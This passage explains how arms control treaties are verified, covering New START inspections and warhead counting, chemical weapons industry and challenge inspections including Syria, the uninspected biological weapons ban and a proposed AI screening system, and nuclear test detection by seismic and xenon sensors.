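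Inspectors still saw only part of each arsenal. They never saw an uncovered warhead. They could not count warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons, because New START didn't limit either. The State Department analysis lists both as subjects for a later treaty. At a declared base, inspectors could look into any container or building large enough to hold a missile, but they had no right to visit undeclared sites. The visits could therefore reveal omissions from a country's declaration only at declared bases. Elsewhere, each side depended on its satellites and spies.

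Critics thought New START gave too much away. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* argued that it was reasonable to expect verification at least as thorough as START's, and called what the negotiators had produced a "Potemkin village". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that 18 inspections under New START were equivalent to 28 under START, because each Type One inspection did the work of two earlier ones. It added that inspectors now had 35 sites to cover instead of 70, and cited Admiral Mullen, then the most senior US military officer, who said there would be almost twice as many inspections per site as before.

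Mullen's figure depends on counting each Type One visit as two. START allowed 28 short-notice visits a year to 70 sites, or 0.4 per site. New START allowed 18 visits a year to 35 sites, or about 0.5 per site, and reaches 0.8 only if Type One visits are counted double. The defenders were right that New START newly allowed inspectors to check the actual number of warheads on a particular missile. Their answer was weaker on Votkinsk, where notifications and satellite observation replaced the monitors stationed at the gate.

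### Counting rules

A limit on warheads needs a rule for counting them, and negotiators choose that rule partly based on what the other side can observe. START assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. If the agreed number for a type was ten, 50 such missiles counted as 500 warheads, even if some carried fewer. Each side could count the other's missiles by satellite and multiply by the agreed number, although inspectors still had to check that no missile carried more than that number.

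The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to 2,200 "operationally deployed" warheads. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Threat Assessment Brief* notes that the treaty did not define this term. Without a common rule, each country counted warheads by its own method, and the treaty had no verification system.

For missiles, New START switched to counting the reentry vehicles on board. Each counted as one warhead, even if it carried a conventional explosive, so inspectors did not have to find out what was under the cover. Counting weapons on board would not have worked for bombers, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on them day to day and inspectors would have counted zero. The negotiators therefore agreed to count each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead.

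Take a country with 1,490 warheads on its missiles and 60 bombers, each able to carry 16 nuclear weapons:

| Rule for bombers | Bombers add | Total | Within the 1,550 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count what is on board | 0 | 1,490 | Yes |
| Count one per bomber (New START) | 60 | 1,550 | Yes |
| Count full capacity | 960 | 2,450 | No |

Under the New START rule, the country complies exactly, yet it could deliver 900 more weapons than its official total. The rule doesn't measure firepower, but it lets inspectors count aircraft instead of tracking bombs in storage. There was also a strategic reason for the rule, according to the State Department analysis. Bombers are slow and unsuited to a surprise first strike, so the two governments regarded them as stabilising and were content to count fewer weapons than the bombers could carry. The figure of 1,550 is therefore not the number of warheads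 that either side could use, and totals under START and New START can't be compared without adjusting for the different rules.

### Access in exchange for access

New START let American and Russian inspectors stand a few metres from the other country's missile warheads, on bases that are among the most sensitive places either country has. Both countries accepted this because neither could inspect the other's bases without opening its own. Reciprocity also restrained what each side asked for, since a country that demanded to see uncovered warheads would have had to uncover its own. The sensitivity of the sites therefore did more to limit what inspectors saw than to decide whether they could visit.

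The Treaty on Open Skies extended the exchange to more than thirty states in Europe and North America. From 2002, its members flew unarmed aircraft with agreed types of camera over one another's territory. Each had to accept a quota of flights, and any member could obtain copies of the pictures. The United States learned little from the flights that it could not learn from its satellites, but allies and neutral countries without satellites gained evidence of their own. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights and left in 2020. Russia left in 2021, and the treaty continues among the remaining members.

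Access that depends on reciprocity can also end on both sides at once. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile and Russia denied it. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) recounts. In August 2022, Russia withdrew all its sites from inspection under a clause meant for exceptional circumstances such as natural disasters. It argued that inspections were no longer reciprocal because sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States.

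In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the United States and its NATO allies sought its defeat in Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits, but both countries stopped exchanging data.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, "without verification", as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* puts it. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington let the deadline pass without replying. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START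 and What’s Next?*, 2026).

No such treaty exists yet. The United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021, and their officials met in Geneva on 23 February, as Fakti.bg reported from a Reuters story. On 19 November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders gave no time frame and did not mention negotiations on reducing arsenals. The United States and Russia still have their monitoring satellites, but their promises under New START not to jam them or hide from them ended with the treaty.

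### Did verification fail, or political will?

Baker finds no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START and New START, and the few known attempts at a serious violation were all detected. Both countries also announced that they had met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Russia suspended the treaty because of the war in Ukraine, not because of anything an inspector had found or missed. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball faults Trump for letting the treaty expire without trying to negotiate a successor, and all three governments for not preparing serious proposals.

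A record of known failures leaves out any violation that nobody noticed. The INF case is also less reassuring than it looks. The permanent inspectors had left years before the disputed missile appeared, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence, which it could not fully publish. It detected what it considered a violation, but Russia neither admitted it nor gave up the missile. On the American account, the monitoring worked, but nothing the United States did in response restored compliance.

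Critics of the old arrangements also object that they left out China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that an agreement that ignores China's build-up would make the United States and its allies less safe. The Los Angeles Times puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, up from 200 in 2020. Better inspections in Russia would not have answered the objection about China. China refuses three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Reciprocal inspection also offers less to a country with a smaller arsenal. If China opened its bases on equal terms, it would expose a larger share of its deterrent than its rivals would of theirs.

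On balance, political will failed first, since the two governments knew how to carry out the inspections and had done so for years. But the system depended on both governments continuing to consent to every visit, and it had no independent inspectorate to keep even a reduced presence while relations were bad. Inspections may also be hard to restore. The Federation of American Scientists says that funding cuts at the State Department and other US agencies have reduced the capacity to carry out a new agreement, even if the politics allowed one. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian arms control negotiator cited in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, thinks that an informal promise to respect the old limits would be largely symbolic without inspections, though it might add a little predictability.

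## Inspecting industry that has both civil and weapons uses

Missiles have no civil use, so American and Russian inspectors could count the ones they saw. Chemical and biological weapons are harder to recognise, because a country can make them with equipment and ingredients that also produce pesticides, medicines and vaccines. A separate treaty bans each kind. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The CWC has 193 members and the BWC has nearly as many, mostly the same countries, so membership cannot explain why only one of the treaties has inspectors.

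### Three lists of chemicals

The CWC defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas attacks, and holds an amount that fits that use. For example, a waterworks may keep chlorine to treat water, but the same chemical is a weapon if an air force drops it on a village.

The definition also covers poisons that the negotiators did not think of. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog, had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Epibatidine is on none of the treaty's lists. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any chemical used to kill through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether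 it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is for, so the treaty adds three lists, called schedules, that rank chemicals by the danger they pose and how much industry needs them. Each schedule has one threshold for declaring a site and usually a higher one for inspecting it. A fourth group covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

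| Group | Examples | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, sulphur mustard, ricin | 100 g for a research laboratory | Any declared facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2: some peaceful use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold | 49 |
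| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 130 |

A country may keep no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medicine or protection. The thresholds for declaring production exempt thousands of small workshops, but they also exempt some plants that may have the skills and equipment to make a nerve agent. For example, a plant that makes 25 tonnes of a phosphorus compound each year doesn't have to declare it.

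Companies report to a national authority, which files the country's declaration with the OPCW every year. Britain, for instance, filed its 2024 figures on 18 March 2025, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. A country without the necessary laws can't compel its companies to report. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that 62 members have only some of these laws or none. Some of these members have hardly any chemical industry, but the OPCW can't confirm this because it has no complete list of their plants.

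### Choosing and visiting plants

The OPCW inspects Schedule 1 facilities most closely. It inspects Schedule 2 plants according to the risk posed by the chemical and the plant. It selects Schedule 3 plants and other chemical plants at random, weighting the selection to spread inspections across countries and to account for what each plant can do.

The treaty also limits how many visits a country must accept each year to its Schedule 3 and other plants. The limit is three plus 5 per cent of the number of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 1,000 such plants therefore knows that each has at most a 2 per cent chance of a visit in a given year.

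In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241, its pre-pandemic target, for 2027. But Arias warned in March 2026 that poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might make that year's plan unachievable. Money is also a constraint, as late payments by members forced the OPCW to spend its entire reserve in October 2025.

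Members have declared more than 4,000 "other" plants that are open to inspection, so 130 visits a year reach about 3 per cent of them. If every plant were equally likely to be chosen, each would have roughly a one-in-four chance of a visit in ten years (1 − 0.97^10). This is enough to find careless reporting across an industry, but a single plant that breaks the rules would probably escape a routine visit.

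A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice, and the inspection can last four days. Inspectors compare production and sales records with the declaration, walk through the plant, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The "other" plants get five days' notice, and the inspection normally lasts one day. Inspectors can analyse samples, but in 2025 they planned this for only six missions. They can set their instruments to report only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so a company doesn't have to reveal everything in its product.

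Chemical companies cooperated, although they might have been expected to resist. They advised the negotiators from the 1980s onwards, opened plants for trial inspections and helped to work out how to protect trade secrets. In 1997 the main American trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. Companies wanted to distance themselves from poison gas and to protect their exports. From 2000, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so American exporters would have lost business if the United States had refused to join.

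### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, but the CWC lets a member demand a challenge inspection anywhere else. For example, country A could demand one if it suspected that country B was making nerve agent at an undeclared pesticide plant.

A sends the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council a request that names the site, explains A's suspicion and identifies the part of the treaty that B may be breaking. The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all its members (31 votes) find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. A and B may not vote. If the Council is divided or does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. B learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land and cannot refuse the inspection (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use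 technologies*).

The two sides may then argue about the perimeter that A has drawn around the plant on a map. If B objects, it has 24 hours from the team's landing to propose a different perimeter, which should contain everything inside A's. B must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of landing, and negotiations over the perimeter can last another 72 hours. If they fail, B's perimeter becomes final, but B still has to let the inspectors inside A's original one within 108 hours of landing. Counting the 12 hours' notice, B could have five days between learning of the inspection and letting the inspectors into the plant.

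The treaty makes it riskier for B to use the time to clean up. Within 12 hours of the team's landing, B must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and inspectors take over at the exits when they reach it. They may search departing lorries, but not people or private cars. They may also take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. Nerve agents can leave traces for years. British chemists found breakdown products of sarin in soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after an attack.

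Inside, B can use managed access, which some researchers now want to adapt for data centres. B may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also limit how many rooms inspectors can enter, but let them choose which ones. If they pick 20 of 50 rooms at random, they have a 40 per cent chance of including the only room with evidence in it. If three rooms have evidence, they have about a 79 per cent chance of including at least one. When B restricts access, it has to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance some other way. For example, it might keep a machine covered but let inspectors take a wipe sample from its outlet.

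The team has 84 hours inside unless B agrees to more. It delivers preliminary findings within 72 hours of returning and a final report within 30 days. The Council then considers whether B broke the treaty and whether A abused its right to request an inspection. If A did, it may have to pay for the inspection.

### Why no member has asked for one

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. One explanation is that the threat of inspection deters violations. A government considering building a secret plant knows that inspectors could arrive at short notice and that blocking them would take 31 votes.

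But deterrence is a weaker explanation for the lack of requests because members have had many serious suspicions. The United States has for years publicly accused Russia and Iran of violating the treaty without demanding an inspection in either country. Requesting an inspection carries risks that a public accusation does not. The accusing government may have to reveal intelligence to pick the right building. If it picks the wrong one, or if the suspect removes the evidence before inspectors arrive, their report will help the suspect. The suspect may also retaliate with a request of its own.

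Members also have easier options. In 2025, Benin, Chad and Mauritania, with support from Guinea-Bissau, asked Sudan through the Council to clarify allegations of chemical weapons use in its civil war. Sudan replied, and the countries began a dialogue. OPCW staff could do little more than watch because, as the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) explains, they cannot start an investigation themselves.

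The high political risk of accusing another state explains the record of inspection requests better than deterrence does. The threat of inspection may still have discouraged some countries from starting a weapons programme, but nobody can count them. However, each public accusation that no member follows with a request for inspection makes the threat a little less believable. Letting the inspectorate open such cases itself would spare members some of the political risk, but many of them would be reluctant to give it that power.

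### Syria from 2013 to 2026

In August 2013, a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people. Syria joined the CWC within weeks to avert threatened Western air strikes, under a plan the United States and Russia negotiated. It declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries helped remove and destroy the declared stockpile during a civil war, and the OPCW verified the destruction.

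This addressed whether most of Syria's declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to investigate gaps and contradictions. The team identified 26 outstanding issues, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. It had resolved only seven by March 2026. For more than a decade, the OPCW told its members that it could not regard Syria's declaration as accurate and complete. It suspected that more than 100 other locations were connected to chemical weapons.

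Meanwhile, chemical attacks continued in Syria, and the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to establish whether chemical weapons had been used. The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible. A joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations began investigating responsibility in 2015, but it closed in 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. In 2018 a majority of CWC members bypassed the veto by giving the OPCW its own Investigation and Identification Team.

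The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds". Its fifth report, in January 2026, concluded that a helicopter controlled by a Syrian air force unit had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder in an attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The cylinder hit a cave system and injured 35 people. The members had suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021 after earlier findings of this kind, the first time they had done this to any country. The suspension punished Syria publicly but did not give inspectors access, and the identification team could not enter the country until February 2025.

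The OPCW gained access after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. By March 2026, its staff had visited 20 locations, interviewed people from the old programme and received tens of thousands of documents. Their findings confirmed that the former government had deliberately left important parts of the programme out of its declaration. Progress was slow, partly because of minefields and insecurity. The OPCW also needed voluntary contributions, since its regular budget did not cover most of the work.

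In May 2026 inspectors reached several high-priority sites and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*. Syria arrested 18 suspects, including former generals (JNS, *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*). In July the OPCW's members restored Syria's voting rights, and in August Syria destroyed 42 of the bombs, which inspectors verified. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, calls this the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. She adds that in early November a team found what it believes is equipment for producing or using such weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

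Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW was assigning blame too fast and had compromised itself long ago. Syria's new government does have an interest in blaming the old one, so the inspectors' samples and documents matter more than the government's statements. The new government has also made mistakes. In January 2026, inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. They had asked Syria to leave the cylinders in place, but when they arrived, officials told them the cylinders were gone. Officials later said that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The OPCW informed all its members, and Syria promised to investigate.

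The OPCW recognised that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but it could not find the hidden weapons while the government obstructed it, much as the IAEA could not make North Korea open its waste sites. The Council's special decision of 2013 already let members name additional sites without a challenge inspection. Stronger inspection rights would probably have changed little unless the government was willing to honour them.

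The arrangements for Syria don't apply automatically elsewhere. The OPCW has made three technical visits to Ukraine at the country's request. Laboratories confirmed that samples from the front contained CS, a riot control agent that police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. The visits did not establish who had used it. Members must declare which riot control agents they hold but don't have to accept regular inspections of them. In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation, which blamed Russia, and Britain called for the OPCW to identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). The members would have to authorise that separately.

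### Why biology gives a weaker signal

Chemical inspectors can check quantities, because a factory needs a comparable mass of ingredients to make a tonne of sarin, and its purchases, stocks and waste should agree with its declared products. Bacteria multiply, so no inspectorate could account for them by quantity as the IAEA does for plutonium. A culture that doubles every hour grows about a billionfold in 30 hours (2^30) if it has enough nutrients. A millionth of a gram could in principle become a kilogram, so a secret programme can begin with a vial that fits in a pocket.

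Inspectors also learn less from biological equipment than from chemical equipment. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine one week and for a weapon the next, and staff can sterilise it between batches. Finding a dangerous organism doesn't prove that a site is making weapons either. Anthrax occurs naturally in soil, and a laboratory needs live samples to develop a vaccine against it. By contrast, it is very hard to find an innocent explanation for a chemical at a pesticide plant that forms only when sarin breaks down.

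Permitted and prohibited biological work differ largely in purpose. Defensive researchers may test how long a germ survives in the air to design masks or detectors, and a weapons designer would run much the same test. The BWC allows microbes and toxins in types and quantities that peaceful or protective work justifies, but it sets no numerical limits that inspectors could check.

Toxins such as ricin come from living things but do not reproduce, and both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban them as weapons. Ricin is also listed in Schedule 1 of the chemical treaty, so its producers can face declarations and inspections that anthrax producers don't. In the OPCW's first trial test of biotoxin analysis, 23 of 28 laboratories got the maximum score. Biological origin alone is therefore no obstacle to verification. More of the difficulty comes from biological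 agents' ability to grow, their presence in nature and their overlap with ordinary research.

### A ban without inspectors

The BWC dates from 1972, when the Soviet Union still rejected inspections on its territory. Western governments also doubted that biological weapons had much military value, so many were content with a ban without verification. A member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, whose permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support. The Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions.

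The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the programme, which the treaty had no means of detecting.

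After the revelations, members reconsidered whether they could verify the ban. From 1992 to 1993, a group of government experts called VEREX studied 21 possible measures, including declarations, satellite images, sampling, interviews and inspections. It concluded that no measure would be enough by itself but that some combinations could strengthen confidence in compliance. Formal negotiations on a protocol began in 1995.

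By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants, and created an organisation to make a limited number of visits to declared sites and investigate suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes could not fix it. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. Other countries also had objections, especially over export controls, but the American decision ended the negotiations.

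Companies had a large part in this. American drug and biotechnology firms opposed routine visits but could accept investigations of specific suspicions. A drug company has more to lose from a stolen sample than most chemical manufacturers, because a few living cells can contain a production strain that took years to develop. The firms also had less to gain from the protocol, since staying outside it would not have cut them off from an established export market.

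Only the voluntary annual reports remained. Members had agreed in 1986 to exchange these "confidence-building measures" and expanded them in 1991. Governments use the reports to describe their high-security laboratories, biodefence research, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes. In recent years roughly 100 of the nearly 190 members have filed one. Some let only other members read their reports, and no body checks whether the reports are true. The treaty's permanent office in Geneva has only a handful of staff, while the OPCW has several hundred.

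### Assurance or false comfort?

Opponents argue that inspections would create a false sense of security, which would be worse than none. A government could clean a fermenter before the inspectors arrived and then cite their report as proof of innocence, while honest countries would have exposed their biodefence work and their companies' secrets for nothing. Supporters reply that a government that cheated would have to keep its buildings, records, purchases and employees' stories consistent. That takes a lot of work, and any inconsistency could give inspectors a reason to look further.

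The evidence from the 1990s supports parts of both arguments. When British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, their hosts denied everything and kept them out of some areas, but the experts saw equipment for testing aerosols and left more suspicious than when they arrived. In Iraq, UN inspectors at first found no weapons at Al Hakam, which the government described as an animal feed plant. They later learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use, and much of it was missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents at Al Hakam.

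The early visits to Al Hakam could easily have been falsely reassuring. Trade records gave the inspectors a number to check, which the bacteria themselves could not provide. The inspectors also had the Security Council's backing and could return repeatedly, far more than the 2001 protocol would have allowed.

Wasil and colleagues treat the BWC as evidence that verification is essential. The Soviet programme shows that a ban without checks can fail on a huge scale, but not that the inspections proposed in 2001 would have worked against a similar programme. They would probably have helped inspectors find false declarations and honest governments answer accusations, but done little against a small, well-hidden laboratory. An inspectorate could limit the risk of false comfort by reporting only what it had checked. The OPCW did this in Syria, where it verified the destruction of the declared stockpile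 but refused for a decade to call the declaration complete.

### New talks and an AI proposal

In December 2022 the BWC's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. It has met in Geneva since March 2023, and its seven subjects include compliance and verification. Some members want to start with a legally binding protocol, while others prefer to begin with smaller steps, such as a body to review scientific developments and another to support cooperation. In December 2024 the group failed to reach consensus on a package that included both bodies. Its sessions in 2025 did not produce a verification system either, and the talks continued into 2026. The group has to finish before the next review conference, due by the end of 2027.

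President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI-based verification system that every country could trust. This was a notable change of tone for the United States, which had rejected the protocol, but he did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen after it flagged a suspected violation.

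AI could plausibly help compare annual reports with scientific papers, trade records, satellite images and job advertisements. It could have flagged Iraq's purchases of growth medium, for instance, if the suppliers' records had been available. It can't recover information that a government keeps secret, and it still has to distinguish weapons work from research that looks the same.

False alarms would also be a problem, since violators are rare. If the system screened 20,000 laboratories and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the innocent ones, it would flag about 200 innocent laboratories along with any real violators. Somebody would then have to visit them to tell which were which, and the BWC has no inspectors.

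## Detecting nuclear tests from a distance

A large nuclear test can be detected from abroad, whereas American and Russian inspectors had to visit each other's bases to count warheads. An underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so other countries can record it without access to the site. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions and relies mainly on a worldwide sensor network to detect them.

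The treaty is not yet in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology, and nine of those ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. In the meantime, a preparatory commission in Vienna, known as the CTBTO, runs the network. According to a CTBTO fact sheet (2026), 188 states have signed the treaty and 179 have ratified it.

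### Four kinds of sensor

Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record air-pressure waves too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations draw air through filters to collect radioactive particles. Half are also due to collect xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions produce. Only the radionuclide stations can show that an explosion was nuclear, since a big chemical explosion also shakes the ground.

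According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the organisation had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities by the end of 2025.

| Facilities | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | 14 |

Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to monitor all the oceans because sound travels so far in seawater. Xenon detection is the least complete part of the network, with 26 certified systems out of a planned 40. This gap matters because xenon may be the only evidence of a nuclear reaction that escapes from an underground test.

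Host states own and operate the stations, so a government could tamper with one on its own territory or switch it off. Digital signatures on the data help expose tampering but don't prevent a shutdown. In August 2019, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data after a deadly accident at a missile test range released radiation. Russia said sending data was voluntary. But a government can't switch off the stations in neighbouring countries, which would also record a sizeable explosion.

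In the arms control treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as rival states that inspected each other.

### Following one explosion

North Korea has never signed the treaty, yet the network detected all six of its declared tests between 2006 and 2017. The third, on 12 February 2013, produced unusually complete evidence.

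The explosion sent out compressional waves, which push and pull the rock in their direction of travel, and slower shear waves, which move it from side to side. More than 90 of the network's seismic stations recorded the event and sent their data to Vienna, where software looked for wave arrivals that could have come from a single source. Seismologists know how fast the waves travel, so each arrival time narrows down where and when the event happened. The software has to work out latitude, longitude, depth and time, so it needs at least four arrivals, and more arrivals reduce the error. Governments received a first automatic estimate in just over an hour, before North Korea announced the test.

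Analysts then had to distinguish the event from an earthquake. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong shear waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so its compressional waves are strong compared with its shear waves. Depth also helps, because an event 50 km down is too deep to be a nuclear test. The 2013 event was shallow, resembled an explosion and took place very close to North Korea's two earlier tests.

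Its magnitude was 4.9. To convert magnitude into yield, or explosive power, seismologists use rules of thumb based on past tests, such as

magnitude ≈ *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The value of *a* depends on the geology and is about 4.45 for the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and 4.05 for Nevada, where the ground weakens the waves more. A magnitude of 4.9 therefore corresponds to about 4 kilotons with the Kazakhstan value and 14 with the Nevada value. Published estimates for the 2013 test mostly lie between 6 and 16 kilotons. The network can determine where and when an explosion happened much more precisely than how large it was.

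None of this proved that the explosion was nuclear. Nuclear explosions produce radioactive xenon, which hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep through cracks in the rock or escape when somebody reopens a tunnel. Fifty-five days after the test, a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 km away, detected two forms, xenon-133 and xenon-131m. By then, less than 0.1 per cent of the original xenon-133 remained. Xenon-133 halves about every five days and xenon-131m about every twelve, so their ratio shows roughly how old the gas is. The ratio fitted the date of the test, and weather models showed that the air could have come from the test site. Analysts also have to rule out reactors and medical isotope factories, which emit xenon too. The network found no xenon after North Korea's 2009 test, so finding none does not show that an explosion was chemical.

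Monitoring from a distance works this well only when the activity produces a distinctive signal. Some banned gases can be detected this way, but a data centre's heat and power use reveal much less about what its computers are doing.

### Shared data and separate judgements

The CTBTO gives its raw data and its analysis to all signatories and leaves them to judge whether anyone has violated the treaty. The treaty, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), gives all parties an "equal right of verification", whatever their technical and financial capabilities.

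Governments have good reasons to judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. A finding that China or Russia had tested a weapon could lead to sanctions or new American tests, and few governments would leave that decision to international staff. Staff who issued verdicts would also come under pressure from both sides, and a state that disliked a verdict could stop sending data. Governments may also have further evidence from their own national technical means, which the treaty lets them use alongside the network.

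Shared data is most valuable to states without sensors of their own, which would otherwise have to rely on a great power's account of what happened. These states still need people who can interpret the data, so the CTBTO supplies equipment and training, and in 2025 two more countries set up national data centres. The great powers keep an advantage because national sensor systems are often more capable than the CTBTO's (Rombach 2026, *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*).

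### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, long before the network existed, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete test ban. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed sending inspectors to suspicious events. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty was tolerable, and neither came from a technical expert.

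Seismology couldn't settle the question, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose sensors record 70 unexplained events in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors choose at random which events to inspect. Seven inspections have about a 42 per cent chance of including at least one test, and three have about a 20 per cent chance. The calculation doesn't show whether 42 per cent is enough, or whether the improvement over 20 per cent justifies the extra opportunities for espionage.

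The negotiators disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording as well as whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Later that year they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Rombach notes that each country carried out roughly 300 more underground tests between 1974 and 1990. If the US Senate had accepted a complete ban with three inspections a year, some small tests might have gone undetected, but hundreds of large ones would have been illegal.

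### Thirty votes for an inspection

Once the CTBT is in force, any party will be able to request an on-site inspection based on the network's data, national technical means or both. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the suspected state has 72 hours to explain the event. The 51-member Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. An inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour, so 22 members could prevent one by abstaining. This "green light" procedure, in which an inspection needs the Council's approval, differs from the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

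In 1996, negotiators compromised on requiring 30 votes to start an inspection. The United States wanted inspections to be easy to start, because the aftershocks and short-lived gases from a test fade within weeks. China feared that rivals would use inspections to spy on military sites and wanted to require a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes.

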